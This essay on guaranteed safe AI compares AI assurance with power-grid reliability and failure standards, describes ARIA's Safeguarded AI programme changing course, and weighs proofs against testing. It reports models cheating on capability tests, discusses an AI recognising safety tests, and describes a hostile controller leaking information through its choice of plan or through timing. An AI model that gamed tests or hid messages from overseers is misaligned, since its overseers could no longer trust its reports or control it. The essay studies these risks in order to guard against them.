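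Near misses can also be missing from the data. Dietterich imagines a self-driving car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car's records show the required distance, so the system learns nothing, although only the pedestrian's quick reaction prevented a violation. Similarly, operators in California's control room kept the power on by making telephone calls that no planning model contained. Dietterich proposes using causal models to compute what would have happened if the person had not reacted. This would help, but it would add another model that can be wrong.

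### Known physics and less predictable people

Grids are easier to model than an AI system's surroundings, because the equations that govern current and voltage are more than a century old and nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, politics or markets. But the advantage is smaller than one might expect, because the errors behind the western break-up in 1996 and the Spanish blackout were hardly errors in physics. Engineers had misjudged how power plants' controls would respond, what customers' equipment was doing, and whether generators followed the rules. A model of an AI system's surroundings would contain many more such elements, and known physics would govern less of it.

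Ammann accepts that the method suits problems involving people only if their individual actions average out reliably. Grid planners depend on this too. Suppose that each of a million customers typically uses 50 percent more or less than average at a given moment. If they vary independently, their total demand typically varies by

50% / √1,000,000 = 0.05%

Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two customers makes the total vary by about 5 percent, 100 times as much as if customers were independent. Averaging works as long as people and machines do not react to the same thing at once. The air conditioners running in August 1996 were all reacting to the same heat, and the data centres in Virginia all reacted to the same dip in voltage.

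A widely used AI system could easily create correlations of this kind. If millions of people ask the same system what to do in an emergency, they may all do much the same thing, and a model of their behaviour based on earlier emergencies will be wrong. Limiting an AI system to a narrow domain, such as managing household batteries or car chargers, does not remove this risk.

### How much failure people accept

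Infrastructure has a good reputation for safety, but the standards it is judged by would be far too loose for some uses of AI. Dietterich gives one death in 100 million hours as an acceptable risk for a self-driving lorry on a motorway. The table compares this with other limits.

| System | Limit on failure | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of power in most of North America | Customers disconnected on one day in ten years | 1 in 10 |
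| Self-driving lorry (Dietterich) | One death per 100 million hours | 1 in 11,400 for a lorry that never stops |
| Civil airliner | One catastrophic failure condition per billion hours | 1 in 114,000 for an aircraft that never lands |
| AI controller in Dalrymple's sample specification | Probability of harming someone below 1 in 10,000 | Depends on the period that the guarantee covers |

A grid that meets its standard may disconnect customers about 1,000 times as often as a limit of one in 10,000 a year would allow, which suggests that a grid's record can establish little about stricter limits. The rows do not rank the systems by safety, because the failures differ greatly in severity.

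Even that limit would be far too loose for a failure that could kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, a yearly probability of one in 10,000 amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year. Limiting expected deaths to one a year would require a probability of one in eight billion. Few people would set a limit for extinction by counting expected deaths alone, and many would want a stricter one. No machine's record and no model's measured error rate comes close to supporting even a figure of one in eight billion.

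### Running a grid, and containing a general agent

These differences matter much less for an AI system that runs a grid than for a general agent, one that can pursue almost any goal by writing messages, running programs and spending money. Whether the evidence from infrastructure carries over therefore needs a separate answer for each.

An AI controller for a grid would produce little more than a list of generator outputs and switch positions every few minutes. Engineers already have a model of the grid, its operating limits, and software to fall back on. Ammann's 2026 thesis for Safeguarded AI describes an arrangement in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller are certified as a whole. People would tolerate about as many failures as they do now, and could restart the grid after most of them. The infrastructure record therefore carries over almost directly to this use,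 including the risk of trusting a flawed model, since a verifier in 1996 would have accepted the standard model of the western grid as readily as the planners did.

The controller's ability to search would still matter. A program told to minimise cost tends to run the grid close to whatever limits the model contains, and California's operators complained that their dispatch software did this. A hostile controller could also hide information or harmful effects in its choice among acceptable plans. If each of 100 generators has ten settings, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and choosing one can carry up to 332 bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only one that meets the requirements. The AI system can then only supply that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit. For a grid, this could mean requiring the cheapest safe plan, with a fixed rule for ties.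 Proving that a plan is the cheapest is much harder than proving it is safe, so Ammann also allows a looser limit on the information in the choice.

For a general agent, even the first step of the approach is difficult. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would build a conservative model of human psychology. A second commenter inferred an answer from her proposal, which is to assume that people can safely receive up to some number of bits from a hostile AI system and to stop using it before it reaches that number. At one bit per use, 1,000 uses would convey 125 bytes, roughly one sentence of English. This bound is coherent, but the second commenter pointed out that the system could leak more through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. The bound would also rule out nearly everything people now do with AI assistants. The first commenter asked what share of economically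 valuable work would remain. Ammann gives no figure in her post and claims only that suitable domains are more common than people think.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that accepts strict limits may lose to one that does not. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a tool that only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as somebody puts it in a loop and carries out its suggestions. Ammann responds that narrow guarantees can still make power grids, water supplies and software harder for anyone's AI to attack. This approach tries to protect what a general agent might damage, rather than prove that the agent is safe. The evidence from infrastructure and verified software bears directly on that aim, which the British programme has also moved towards.

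### How ARIA changed course

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to show that powerful AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks. It hoped these demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. According to ARIA's funding page, the plan included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, followed by applications in energy, clinical trials and telecommunications.

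In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled the £18 million award. Dalrymple explained that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that most of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would probably have selected no team. ARIA redirected the money to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

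ARIA then dropped the planned second round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, though the first-round projects continued. The programme's main page says that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A safe way to use AI on a grid does less to reduce the overall danger if anyone can obtain a dangerous model and use it without a gatekeeper. The 2026 thesis also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would work to make society more resilient. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains an adviser. Of the programme's £59 million, £22 million is going to eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

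ARIA did not cite inaccurate grid models as a reason for the change, so the change is not direct evidence for the undermining reading. It does count against the larger hope that guarantees would govern how the world deploys powerful AI, a hope that depended on politics and timing as much as on mathematics. The change also shifts work towards software, where proofs have their best record, and delays the grid demonstrations that would have tested the analogy most directly.

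In the new projects, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions about attackers, and a separate team then attacks each finished system. Many earlier proofs were not tested this way. Attackers can find a false assumption in the proof, as researchers did when they tested the verified distributed systems.

The thesis also implies that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will need to examine those most carefully. Dickson had made much the same point as a criticism. He expected AI to help with proving, but thought that many of the greatest difficulties came earlier, in modelling and specification. By 2026 the two sides largely agreed about this but disagreed about how much AI could help with modelling and specification.

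AI systems can draft specifications too, and ARIA is funding tools that show people counterexamples and hidden assumptions. But *Accountable partial understanding* warns that an AI-generated statement is not yet a verified one, and that people must be able to inspect the evidence independently. No program can check that a specification expresses what people want, although a small one can check a proof. The thesis itself assumes that leading AI models will stay reasonably easy to steer through 2030, which Ammann lists as an open question.

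### The alternative of testing alone

Guaranteed safe AI could fall well short of a guarantee and still be better than testing alone, which is closer to how developers assess general agents today. Testing's great advantage is that it examines the real system and needs no world model. For example, random testing found faults in the CompCert compiler that its proof did not cover.

Testing powerful AI has weaknesses besides the enormous number of trials needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Dietterich notes that statistical guarantees hold only if the system's later use resembles its training data. Test results likewise carry over only if later use resembles the test data, and an attacker will deliberately choose situations that resemble neither. Some tests are also too dangerous to run, and Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argue in *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems that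 nobody can test safely.

Cheating also distorts the results. In Kouremetis's tests under ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Earlier audits of similar tests had found cheating in at most 3.4 percent of successful runs, compared with 37.1 percent in his. The audits covered different models and used different methods, but a gap that large suggests testers can miss most of what they are trying to measure. These tests were meant to measure how capable the models were, but an AI system that could recognise a safety test might cause a similar error about how dangerous it is.

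Better testing can find rare failures much faster. Dietterich describes a study of software that detects runways for aircraft. Random sampling found failures in only 0.6 percent of cases. A method that concentrated on suspicious conditions found them in 57.2 percent. To turn such results into a failure rate, testers have to correct for having looked in the worst places:

estimated risk = (1/N) · Σ harm(sᵢ) · P(sᵢ)/Q(sᵢ)

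Here N is the number of tests, harm(sᵢ) is 1 if test i ends in harm and 0 otherwise, Q(sᵢ) is how often the testers choose situation sᵢ, and P(sᵢ) is how often it occurs in real use. If testers try thick fog 100 times as often as pilots meet it, each failure in fog counts as one hundredth of a failure. But P comes from a model of the world. If fog is ten times as common as the model assumes, the estimated risk from fog is one tenth of its true value.

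Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that the difficulty moves into the world model therefore applies to this kind of testing too. Ammann is right that both approaches rely on assumptions, but they fail in different ways. Testing can reveal a fault that nobody thought to model, while a proof can cover cases the testers didn't consider.

Recent assessments favour combining methods. A literature review by Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, calls traditional testing insufficient for modern machine learning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that new standards, regulations and testing methods are all needed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes formal verification among several kinds of evidence, such as expert judgement, and proposes judging it partly by how well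 the verified model matches the real system.

Developers can prove less about a general agent than about a grid controller, because nobody has a world model good enough to prove the agent's behaviour safe. They can still prove things about the software that surrounds the agent, such as which files the agent can change and which machines it can reach. They would have to rely on testing and monitoring to check what the agent does within those limits.
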